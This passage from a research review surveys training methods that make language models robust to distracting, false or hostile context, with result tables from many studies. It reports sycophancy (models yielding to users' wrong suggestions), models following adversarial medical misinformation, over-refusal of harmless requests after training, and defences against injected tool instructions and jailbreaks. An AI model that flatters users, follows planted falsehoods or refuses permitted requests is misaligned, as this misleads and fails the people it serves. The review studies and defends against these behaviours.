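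Suppose the first response uses the hint and answers correctly, the second cites a distractor but answers correctly from memory, and the third cites the distractor and answers incorrectly. If only the answer counts, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so training encourages the first two equally. If RARE adds 1 point for the right reference, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, so training encourages the first response, discourages the third, and neither encourages nor discourages the second.

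Even when all three answers are right, RARE can teach the model which response used the right source. Rewards for the answer alone would be equal, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. During training, the share of reasoning that followed distractors fell steadily, and final accuracy was higher than with rewards for the answer alone.

For the extra reward, the judge needs references to compare with, so someone has to write or generate them for the training questions. RL also takes considerable computation. For the two smaller models, four of the eight graphics processors ran the judge.

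### The results on noisy inputs

The table gives the harmonic means for each defence. One figure, marked with an asterisk, is a correction of the published value.

| Model | Noise | No defence | Retrieval prompt | SFT | RL on answers | RL with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6* |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chats | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
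| Qwen3-4B | Hard distractors | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B | Random chats | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | Hard distractors | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Random documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Random chats | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
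| Qwen3-30B | Hard distractors | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RL with RARE had the highest average in all nine rows. SFT lowered Qwen3-4B's average by 32% to 41% and Qwen3-30B's by 29% to 34%, and it lowered all 66 individual scores for these two models.

Prompting made little difference to the Qwen models. With hard distractors, however, both prompting and SFT more than doubled the DeepSeek model's average. Nearly all of that increase comes from the shop tasks, where the score rose from 0.8 to 3.5 with prompting and to 3.9 with SFT. Leaving those tasks out gives a different picture:

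| DeepSeek-8B, hard distractors | All 11 datasets | Without the shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.3 | 20.3 |
| Retrieval prompt | 14.4 | 20.9 |
| SFT | 14.7 | 20.4 |
| RL on answers | 23.4 | 32.1 |
| RL with RARE | 25.6 | 34.4 |

The benefit of prompting and SFT almost disappears, while most of the benefit of RL remains. Leaving out the shop tasks can even reverse a result. With random documents, SFT lowered the DeepSeek model's overall average from 11.6 to 8.9. Its score on the shop tasks fell from 1.7 to 1.1, but its average on the other ten datasets rose from 27.9 to 31.0.

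### Which numbers hold up?

For Qwen3-4B with random documents, Lee and colleagues report an average of 55.5 after training with RARE, an improvement of 55%. But the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.6, so the improvement is 25%. The ordinary average is 51.0, which doesn't match the reported figure either. Of the 45 averages in the comparison of defences, 43 are within 0.2 points of the harmonic mean of their 11 scores. The other exception is the DeepSeek model's average with RARE and random documents, which is reported as 23.9 but should be 24.4.

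Even the corrected average of 44.6 depends heavily on one unusual score. On BBEH-Mini, a logic test, Qwen3-4B trained with RARE scored 33.4 when given random documents, compared with 15.9 after RL on answers alone. With the other two kinds of noise, the RARE model scored about 22 on the same test. If it had also scored 22 with random documents, the average would have been 42.0.

A more serious problem is that the scores without a defence differ between the comparison of models and the comparison of defences:

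| Model | Noise | No defence, comparison of models | No defence, comparison of defences | RL with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 45.2 | 35.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chats | 46.5 | 34.8 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard distractors | 32.7 | 24.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Random documents | 49.9 | 45.5 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Random chats | 49.3 | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Hard distractors | 35.0 | 41.6 | 44.4 |

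Individual scores differ even more. With random documents, Qwen3-4B scored 60.0 on AIME25, a mathematics contest, in the comparison of models and 18.7 in the comparison of defences. On BBQ, it scored 54.0 in the first and 91.0 in the second. The comparison of defences labels the model only "Qwen3-4B", so the experiments may have used different versions or settings, although an appendix lists the same Thinking version for both.

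Whether RARE helped this model depends on the baseline. It raised the average by 6 to 9 points over the lower baseline, but changed it by −0.6, −5.7 and +0.7 points relative to the higher one. The lower baseline is fairer if Lee and colleagues ran the untrained and trained models under the same conditions, but the paper doesn't explain why the two baselines differ. The version listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, which has a different subtitle, repeats the main claims in its abstract without correcting any figures.

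The evidence for RL is strongest on the DeepSeek model, whose scores without a defence are identical in both comparisons. RARE raised the model's average with all three kinds of noise, and with hard distractors the gain doesn't depend on the shop tasks. RL on answers alone raised the average with random documents and hard distractors but slightly lowered it with random chats. SFT's harm to the Qwen models is also hard to dismiss, because it was large and affected every dataset.

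RARE's advantage over ordinary RL is less certain. It ranged from 0.2 to 6.5 points, and the largest value depends on the unusual logic score. The comparison has no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Did the defences lower clean accuracy?

Lee and colleagues conclude that RARE improves both clean and noisy results. In an appendix, they report that training with RARE raised performance on the clean versions of the 11 datasets. They present this result in a chart, without giving scores or naming the model in the accompanying text.

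This supports the claim, but it is unclear how strongly. The baselines conflict, so it matters which untrained score the trained model beat. A higher average could also hide lower accuracy on one kind of clean input, such as questions without documents. For prompting, SFT and RL on answers alone, the paper reports accuracy on clean inputs without the defence but not with it, so their effect on that accuracy is unknown.

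RARE may reduce accuracy on clean inputs only slightly. It rewards the model for finding and using helpful context, so it creates no general incentive to disregard what the prompt contains. The model also trains on both kinds of clean input, because NoisyInstruct includes questions with no context and questions with only a hint. Lee and colleagues credit these clean examples for part of the result.

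### Why does SFT fail here and help elsewhere?

Supervised fine-tuning on noisy examples worked well in the studies of retrieved passages by Yoran, Shen and their colleagues, and in the experiment with strong distractors in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*. In *Cutting Through the Noise*, which introduced the PROBLEMATHIC arithmetic problems, irrelevant numbers lowered models' performance by about 26% on average, and fine-tuning Qwen-2 and Mistral models on noisy examples improved it by about 8%.

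Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of SFT on NoisyBench to forgetting. They trained reasoning models on target answers from Nvidia's dataset. To imitate those answers, a model may have to abandon a way of reasoning that worked better.

The mathematics of SFT makes this plausible. For each token in a target answer, training minimises −log p, where p is the model's probability for that token. The gradient on the token's logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 if the model already gives the token a probability of 90% and 0.99 if it gives it 1%. SFT therefore changes the model most where the target is least like what the model would have written. In RL, the model writes the responses itself, so training mainly shifts probability among answers it already produces.

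A mismatch between training and test tasks may add to the damage. The earlier studies mostly trained and tested their models on similar questions, where fine-tuning also taught the right format. NoisyInstruct has little in common with the shop and airline tasks. Most NoisyBench distractors were also longer than 12,000 tokens, while RL's training prompts had at most 4,096 and SFT cut its examples off at 8,192. But the mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because RL used the same training data and did much better. SFT also lowered both Qwen models' scores on the mathematics contest and on GPQA, the science test, even though the training data included mathematics and science.

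Forgetting doesn't explain every result either. With hard distractors, SFT raised the DeepSeek model's mathematics score from 26.7 to 40.0 and its science score from 27.4 to 36.0. This model had learned to reason by SFT on a stronger model's answers, so the new targets may have suited it better. It also started from lower scores on many tasks, so its scores had less room to fall. But with every kind of noise, the same training lowered its score on MultihopRAG, a test that requires combining several documents.

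Testing the models on clean inputs after SFT would help explain the drop in their scores. If clean scores held steady, the models would not have forgotten how to solve the problems, and the cause would be how they handled noise. A second experiment could keep the prompts from NoisyInstruct but replace the target answers with correct ones written by the model itself. If SFT then no longer lowered scores, the likely cause would be the source of the original answers.

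*GSM-Noise* (2026) teaches models to refine a noisy input rather than to produce a full solution. It reports gains of 2% to 12% from prompting, 4% to 13% from SFT and 3% to 25% from RL. RL again has the highest maximum gain, but SFT also helps, perhaps because learning to clean up a question interferes less with a model's reasoning than learning to imitate someone else's solutions. The ranges overlap, however, so the order of the methods could differ between models, and the gains alone don't show whether accuracy on clean inputs fell.

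Newer models may benefit little from these defences on school arithmetic. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested frontier models from 2026 on 1,000 questions built from 100 templates. The models handled clearly irrelevant distractors without trouble and struggled only where the extra text made the question ambiguous. If a defence raised accuracy by only half a point on noisy questions and lowered it by one point on clean ones, it would improve overall accuracy only when more than two thirds of the questions were noisy.

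## Can training keep the clean answers fixed while it removes the effect of noise?

Fine-tuning a model on solutions it didn't write can damage its own way of reasoning, as may have happened to the Qwen models on NoisyBench. A developer can avoid this by training the model on its own answers. The model first answers each question without the noise and is then trained to give the same answer when the noise is present, so nobody has to supply the right answers.

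In its general form, this training minimises

loss = D(p₀(x), p(x + n)) + μ × D(p₀(x), p(x))

Here x is the clean prompt, n is the noise, p₀ is the original model's set of probabilities for the possible answers, and p is the same for the model in training. The first term penalises the trained model if its answer to the noisy prompt differs from the original model's answer to the clean one. The second term penalises drift, meaning any change in the answers to the clean prompt itself, and μ sets its weight. The usual measure of difference, D, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

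D(p₀, p) = sum over all answers of p₀ × ln(p₀ / p)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. TRADES, the method for image classifiers, instead compares the trained model's clean and noisy outputs with each other, so training can change both.

Suppose a question has three options, and a distractor makes the original model favour B over A. The table compares that model with three possible results of training:

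| Model | Clean prompt: A / B / C | Noisy prompt: A / B / C | Noise penalty | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% / 15% / 5% | 30% / 65% / 5% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Version 1 | 50% / 45% / 5% | 50% / 45% / 5% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Version 2 | 60% / 35% / 5% | 80% / 15% / 5% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Version 3 | 80% / 15% / 5% | 75% / 20% / 5% | 0.01 | 0 |

Version 1 gives the same probabilities with and without the noise, but it now gives A a much lower probability on the clean prompt. Without the drift penalty, version 2 would have the lowest loss. If A is right and the model samples its answers, version 2 answers the clean prompt correctly only 60% of the time, down from 80%. With both penalties weighted equally, version 3 has the lowest loss.

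*RAISED* (2026) is a defence for AI agents whose tools may return hostile instructions. It trains the model on clean task histories and on histories with instructions inserted. In both cases, the target is what the frozen original model predicted from the clean history.

*Back to the Question* adds a KL penalty to the usual training on right answers. The penalty pulls the model's answer to the distracted prompt toward its current answer to the clean one. In a model that handles images and text, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy with distractors from 59.3% to 66.6%, and adding the penalty raised it to 69.6%. With a tenth of the weight on the penalty, accuracy was 67.1%. Because the clean answer used as the target changes as the model trains, only the training on right answers can prevent drift on clean prompts.

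### Ignoring a user's suggested answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the version for language models that later work builds on. Their main target was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo in three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint in the prompt.
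2. The researchers add a remark in which the user suggests an answer.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give its original response to the prompt with the remark.

The remark names a random option, so it is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggested. Half of the 10,000 examples include step-by-step reasoning, so the model learns to keep its reasoning as well as its final answer. Chua and colleagues also added 10,000 ordinary requests with GPT-3.5's own replies. Like the drift penalty, these train the model to keep answering clean prompts as before.

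The test used 600 questions from four datasets left out of training, and the suggestion was always wrong. A control model trained on its own answers to clean prompts, which contained only the question.

| Model | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched GPT-3.5 | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Control | 50.2% | 59.9% |
| Consistency training, 50% of examples | 59.0% | 59.4% |
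| Consistency training, 2% of examples | 56.7% | 61.1% |

Before training, the model chose the wrong option 35.5% of the time when it was suggested and 12.5% of the time when it wasn't. Training on a set made up half of consistency examples lowered the rate with the suggestion to 15.6%, which removed most of the suggestion's effect.

Clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points in this measurement and by 1.4 points in a second one (from 62.9% to 61.5%). The margins of error are 2 to 4 points, so the true loss could be zero. The control lost 1.8 points in both measurements, which suggests that any real loss came mainly from retraining the model on its own sampled answers rather than from learning to ignore the suggestions.

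The last row of the table shows the result of training on 100,000 examples, of which 2,000 had suggestions and the rest were ordinary requests. With this much larger share of ordinary requests, training kept most of the gain on noisy inputs and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. The break-even share of noisy inputs therefore falls from 17% to 6%, though both numbers are rough because of the uncertainty in clean accuracy.

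The training also helped against some kinds of noise that it had not included. Across eight of them, the average excess of biased answers fell from 43 to 27 percentage points, compared with 38 for the control. When the noise was an irrelevant fact about an option, such as the position of its first letter in the alphabet, the excess fell from 14 points to 6. When it was an argument for a wrong option, the excess fell only from 67 points to 59, perhaps because the model copied the flawed steps into its own reasoning. The training did not make answers more consistent when the researchers reworded the questions.

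One loss of accuracy did not show up on the ordinary benchmarks. Chua and colleagues tested the model on tasks that require following the user's text even when it looks wrong, such as copying a passage exactly, mistakes included. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after consistency training and to 49.5% in the control. The model had apparently learned to disregard some text it should have followed. When consistency examples made up only 2% of the training data, accuracy on these tasks was 49.9%, no worse than the control's. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of following instructions, stayed at about 8.4 out of 10 in the main experiment.

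### Matching answers or internal states

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, so training can also try to match the computation that leads to the answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared the two approaches. Their activation matching minimises

loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(x + n) − h₀(x)‖²

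where h is the list of numbers that the model in training holds for a token, and h₀ is the original model's list for the same token in the clean prompt. Some earlier experiments copied a model's internal state from a clean run into a noisy one, which requires the clean prompt at answer time. Activation matching trains the model to reach that state from the noisy prompt alone. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, copying the states directly raised the share of wrong suggestions that the model resisted from 49% to 86%.

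The loss covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that are identical in both versions. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every token, the models behaved erratically.

They then trained four of Google's open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning stage switched off. The first three columns of results show the share of questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong suggestion. The last three show accuracy on MMLU without a suggestion.

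| Model | Resisted: untouched | Resisted: output matching | Resisted: activation matching | Clean: untouched | Clean: output matching | Clean: activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
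| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Output matching made every Gemma model at least 9 points more resistant to noise without lowering its clean accuracy, and Gemma 2 27B gained 1.8 points on clean questions. Activation matching did about as well, except that the smallest model lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are less favourable. Its MMLU score fell by 1.2 points after output matching, although Irpan and colleagues conclude that the method did not hurt MMLU performance. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, since the margin of error on the fall would be about 1.0 point even if the scores were independent. Activation matching lowered Flash's clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised its resistance to suggestions by only 0.7 points. Flash had less room to improve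 because it already resisted most suggestions, and it had more correct answers to lose because it already answered 90% of clean questions correctly.

The same study shows how much the source of the targets matters. Irpan and colleagues also trained each model on answers written by the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Flash's clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and the model yielded to suggestions more often than before. Gemma 2 2B's clean accuracy fell from 61.0% to 52.8%, while the other three models changed by less than 2 points. Training on a weaker model's answers therefore does not always lower clean accuracy much, but the two large losses support using a model's own answers.

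Training a model on its own answers does not prevent drift if those answers cover only one kind of behaviour. In another experiment, Irpan and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests that a user had disguised. They kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request, so every training answer was a refusal. After output matching, Flash answered only 73.1% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, down from 98.1%. Its MMLU score also fell about 5 points, to 85.4%, while the two Gemma 3 models' scores did not fall. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests with normal answers would reduce the unnecessary refusals. This would extend the drift penalty to harmless requests, where it was missing.

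*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) compares output matching with a variant that matches how often a behaviour occurs, using gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It tests accuracy on clean inputs with Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy stayed at or below about 25%, too low to reveal much of a drop from training.

### When the clean answer is the wrong target

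Consistency training trains a model to repeat its clean answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. If it worked perfectly, accuracy on noisy inputs would rise only to the model's original accuracy on clean ones. GPT-3.5 was right on 58.6% of the questions in BIG-Bench Hard, one of the datasets that Chua and colleagues trained on, so about two in five of its targets from that dataset were probably wrong. Those targets still taught the model to ignore the suggestion, but they also taught it to repeat its mistake when the suggestion was right.

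The same applies to a model with flaws. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, notes that consistency training can worsen sycophancy in models built to study such flaws. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports effects across 602 training runs whose standard deviation was often larger than their average. Only 80 of those runs matched outputs or activations; the others used different forms of consistency training.

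A more common mistake would be to treat useful context as noise. Suppose x is a question about a company's profits and n is the company's accounts. The original model can't answer x without the accounts, so training would teach it to keep failing even when they are provided. For retrieved documents, x must therefore include the useful passages, leaving only the distractors in n. Whoever builds the training set has to label which passages are which, but the model doesn't need these labels after training.

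User suggestions are a borderline case of noise because a suggestion is useful evidence if the user is likely to know the answer. A model trained to answer as if the suggestion were absent ignores that evidence. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that this training makes a model follow cues less without teaching it which ones to follow.

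Training only on misleading cues is worse still. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on prompts whose cue always pointed to a wrong answer. The model then did well with wrong cues but worse with right ones, probably because it had learned to avoid whatever answer the cue pointed to. Training on an equal mix of right and wrong cues gave balanced results.

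### A gate that opens for bad context

Gated representation fine-tuning is meant to teach a model the distinction that consistency training leaves out. In *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and added a small component that changes the model's internal state only when the context looks unhelpful or contradicts what the model learned in training.

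In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the component acts on h, the model's internal state at the seventh layer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. It computes

new h = h + g × Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The gate, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that the component calculates from h. R reads the state along four directions, and Wh + b gives the values that the component would prefer there. If the directions are perpendicular and of unit length, the new value along each one is

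(1 − g) × old value + g × preferred value

The state doesn't change when the gate is at 0. When the gate is at 1, the component completely replaces the four values and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. Training adjusts about 36,900 numbers, or 0.0005% of the model's size, compared with 2.1 million for the low-rank adapter in the same study.

Zeng and colleagues first asked the model each question three times without context. They classed a question as known if the model answered correctly all three times, and as unknown if it failed all three. They then trained on 100 questions of each kind. The gate should stay closed when a passage supplies the answer to an unknown question or agrees with the model's answer to a known one. It should open when the passage is unhelpful or false and the model can answer correctly without it. They also trained the model to point out when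 a passage is unhelpful and answer from its own knowledge, and to give both its own answer and the passage's when the two conflict.

These are the results on the remaining questions:

| Context | No defence | Low-rank adapter | Edit without a gate | Edit with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known question, random passage | 53.1% | 52.2% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Known question, hard distractor | 44.6% | 47.3% | 67.7% | 68.9% |
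| Known question, short false passage | 34.6% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 60.9% |
| Known question, long false passage | 25.3% | 27.4% | 45.4% | 61.2% |
| Known question, passage that agrees | 99.3% | 97.7% | 94.1% | 99.1% |
| Unknown question, short helpful passage | 97.3% | 95.5% | 89.0% | 98.2% |
| Unknown question, long helpful passage | 97.1% | 89.8% | 88.4% | 97.0% |

The last three rows show clean accuracy with helpful context. The edit without a gate lowered it by 5 to 9 points, while the gated edit kept it within a point of the original. The two edits did almost equally well with irrelevant passages, so the gate prevented nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy without giving up the benefit on noisy inputs. The gate's average value was close to 1 for unhelpful passages, above 0.7 for false ones and below 0.3 for good ones.

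The gate needed training labels that marked when it should open. When Zeng and colleagues trained it without them, accuracy with helpful passages fell to between 90% and 92%.

The model still got more than a quarter of the known questions wrong when a random passage came first, although it had answered all of them correctly without context. A second step raised accuracy to about 98% with both random passages and hard distractors. When the model flagged a problem with the passage in its reply, the system asked the original model again and used that answer. The extra call takes time, and accuracy is so high partly because the test contains only questions that the model had already answered correctly three times.

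The result for false passages is harder to judge. If the scoring gives credit for any reply that includes the right answer, 61% overstates how often the user would end up with it, because a reply that contains both the right answer and the false one leaves the user to choose.

The gate protected clean accuracy slightly less well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 98.0% with passages that agreed with the model, and rose from 51.7% to 70.9% with random passages. For known questions with these two kinds of passage, the defence would raise overall accuracy if more than about 8% of the passages were random.

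The experiment omits some of the hardest cases. It excludes questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, where the gate would have no clear evidence of whether the model can answer on its own. It pairs unknown questions only with helpful passages, so the gate could learn to admit any passage on an unfamiliar topic. Each prompt also contains a single passage, while a search system usually returns several of mixed quality. A single gate value for the whole prompt might then suppress good evidence or admit bad evidence.

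### Averaging the old and new weights

Another way to limit drift is to fine-tune the model without restraint and then move its weights part of the way back. The method comes from image classification, where Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, called it WiSE-FT. If θ₀ is a weight before fine-tuning and θ₁ is the same weight afterwards, the final model uses

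θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

for every weight, usually with α at one half. The combined model is no larger or slower than the original.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to classify the photographs in ImageNet. They also tested it on five variants of that dataset, including one of sketches.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of the five variants |
|---|---|---|
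| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Half-and-half average | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning improved performance on the target task but reduced it on the variants. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights produced a model that did better than either one on both the target task and the variants.

This is easiest to explain when only the last layer of the network changes, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points in one model and trails by 1 in the other. It leads by 1 in the average, so the combined model is right. If it instead leads by 1 in the first model and trails by 3 in the second, the combined model is wrong. Averaging therefore helps when each model is more confident on the inputs it handles well, which Wortsman and colleagues found to be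 true of CLIP. The argument no longer holds exactly when every layer has changed. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives useless results, but it can work when one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

Wortsman and colleagues also tried penalizing the squared distance between the new and old weights during training as an alternative to averaging, but no penalty strength matched the best results from averaging.

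For a defence against noisy context, θ₀ would be the original language model and θ₁ the version trained on noise. The aim would be to keep most of the gain in noisy accuracy while recovering clean accuracy. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) shows that averaging can work in language models, but for a different purpose. It combined early and late versions of Gemma-2-2B from supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, to keep the variety of the early version's solutions and the accuracy of the late one. Neither that experiment nor the one on CLIP added distractors to a prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about noisy context. A developer who already has a noise-trained model could test the idea without further training, by measuring clean and noisy accuracy at each new value of α.

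## Does the trade-off change when the context is false or hostile?

False context, unlike irrelevant text, gives the model a competing answer. For example, a passage stating that the capital of Germany is Munich conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge. Relying more on that knowledge would help the model answer correctly here, but it would also lower accuracy on clean inputs, because the model would reject correct passages that contradict its mistakes.

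### When the model and the passage disagree

Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly from memory. Each question comes with a passage that states an answer, and nine in ten passages are right, whether or not the model knows the answer. The questions then fall into four groups:

| | Passage right | Passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 | 8 |
| Model wrong | 18 | 2 |

The choice between the passage and the model's own answer matters only in the 26 cases where one is right and the other wrong. A model that always follows the passage answers 90 questions correctly, with 100% accuracy when the passage is right and 0% when it is wrong. A model that always keeps its own answer gets 80 right, with 80% accuracy whether the passage is right or wrong. It looks perfectly robust because false passages never change its answers, but it gets ten more questions wrong.

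Let a be the model's accuracy from memory, t the share of passages that are right, and f the share of these conflicts in which the model follows the passage. Then

accuracy = a × t + f × (1 − a) × t + (1 − f) × a × (1 − t)

Raising f increases accuracy when t is greater than a. A model that can't distinguish good passages from bad ones should therefore follow all of them if they are more reliable than its memory, and none otherwise.

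A general warning to distrust the context lowers f for both right and wrong passages. Each point by which f falls lowers accuracy with right passages by 1 − a points and raises accuracy with wrong passages by a points. By the break-even formula, the warning raises overall accuracy when the share of wrong passages exceeds 1 − a, the model's own error rate. This threshold is 20% for the model in the example, 5% for a model that is right 95% of the time, and 60% for one that is right 40% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a user's suggested answer.

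The model can beat both policies if it can judge which passages are true, for example from their sources, other passages or its own confidence. If it followed 95% of the right passages that contradict its own answer and only 30% of the wrong ones, it would answer about 95 questions correctly, with an accuracy of 99% when the passage is right and 56% when it is wrong.

### How far false health advice shifts answers

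Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, measured the size of the problem. They asked six models whether medical treatments work, for example whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Each prompt contained either no document or a single one. Some documents were web pages that medical evidence supported or contradicted, and others were adversarial texts that a language model had produced to mislead. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the established medical answer, for 27 neutrally worded questions about general health:

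| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Most damaging adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

All six models followed the most damaging texts almost every time, even when they could answer correctly without a document.

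The simplest defence is to remove the documents. Llama-3 8B would lose 12.3 points where the documents are helpful and gain 43.3 where they are harmful, so removal would be worthwhile if more than 22% of the documents were harmful. Claude 3.5 Haiku gains 27 points from helpful documents, and its threshold is 44%. For the most damaging documents, the thresholds fall to 13% for Llama and 28% for Claude.

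These shares are rough. The scores without a document are based on 27 answers per model, and the 95% interval for Llama's 81.6% runs from 67% to 96%. The published intervals for the scores with documents are probably too narrow, because the 229 helpful pages and 175 harmful ones concern the same 27 questions.

Resistance also depended on the topic. On 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments, 14.5% to 31.1% of answers were correct with the most damaging texts, compared with at most 4.4% on general health questions. Greater accuracy without a document doesn't fully explain the difference. Without one, GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate on the COVID-19 questions (86.3%) than on general health, yet it still answered 19.2% of them correctly with the most damaging texts. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers focused more on COVID-19 misinformation in later training. A defence tested only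 on well-known falsehoods could therefore look stronger than it is.

Adding evidence may have fewer drawbacks than removing it. Amirshahi and colleagues found that helpful documents could preserve GPT-4.1's accuracy when the prompt also contained misleading ones, and that the order of the two hardly mattered.

### Why one bad passage in twenty does so much harm

Search results usually mix good and bad text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, describe how models weigh such mixtures with a rule from research on animal learning, the Rescorla–Wagner model. In their notation, one more experience of stimulus i changes the strength of its association by

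ΔVᵢ = αᵢ × β × (λ − Vᵢ − γ × sum of the other strengths)

Here αᵢ is how noticeable the stimulus is, β is the speed of learning, λ is the largest total strength possible, and γ is the weight on competing stimuli. For a language model, Wang and colleagues let Vᵢ be the probability that the answer draws on context of type i. These probabilities sum to 1, and λ is also 1, so the rule reduces to

ΔVᵢ = k × (1 − Vᵢ)

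where k is roughly constant if the total amount of context stays the same. The rarer a type of context is in the answer, the more another piece of it adds. If k were 0.3, one piece of fake news would have a 30% chance of shaping the answer, two would have 51%, and three would have 66%.

The analogy is loose. In the original rule, γ is normally 1. The bracket would then be zero once the strengths sum to 1, and nothing would change. The adapted rule needs a smaller γ, so it describes the curve more than it explains it. Wang and colleagues also call the connection approximate.

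Their test set pairs questions with relevant text and four kinds of inappropriate text from existing datasets: private data, fake news, hate speech and false statements. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers. In the main experiments, each prompt had 20 segments, and the researchers rotated their positions so that no segment benefited from its place in the prompt. GPT-4o rated each answer on how closely it matched the reference and how free it was of inappropriate content, and the average of the two ratings is the "response quality" score.

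Wang and colleagues first tried ordinary fine-tuning with a fixed proportion of inappropriate text. It worked well when the test had the same proportion. At other proportions, the tuned models did much worse and sometimes fell below the untuned model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training mixture. A model trained on only one mixture can learn how much text to discount without learning to identify which text is inappropriate. Training on several proportions helped but still didn't cover the full range.

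Wang and colleagues' method, RW-Steering, trains the model to judge every segment and then write its answer, all in one continuous response. Because the answer follows from the judgments, the model practices using them. Training models to detect bad segments as a separate task had brought little or no further improvement in their answers. The team also added examples with at most three inappropriate segments, since the first few do the most harm.

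The comparison below also includes a filter, in which the model labels each segment and a simple rule deletes those it labels inappropriate. The model is a small Qwen2. The first row shows the clean condition, which has only helpful context.

| Inappropriate share | No defence | Filter | RW-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 61.9 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| 10% | 59.2 | 72.1 | 75.1 |
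| 25% | 59.3 | 58.4 | 75.8 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

Without a defence, the first bad segment lowered the score by 12.2 points, and the next eighteen together lowered it by another 14.1. An imperfect filter therefore works poorly against several bad segments, because missing even one leaves much of the damage. A filter that catches each bad segment with 80% probability removes all of a group of five only about a third of the time. The filter recovered most of the loss when there was one bad segment, but with five the score was slightly lower than with no defence.

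Neither method lowered the score on clean inputs. Steering raised it by 3.5 points, but that gain may come from learning the task, since the baseline model was not fine-tuned.

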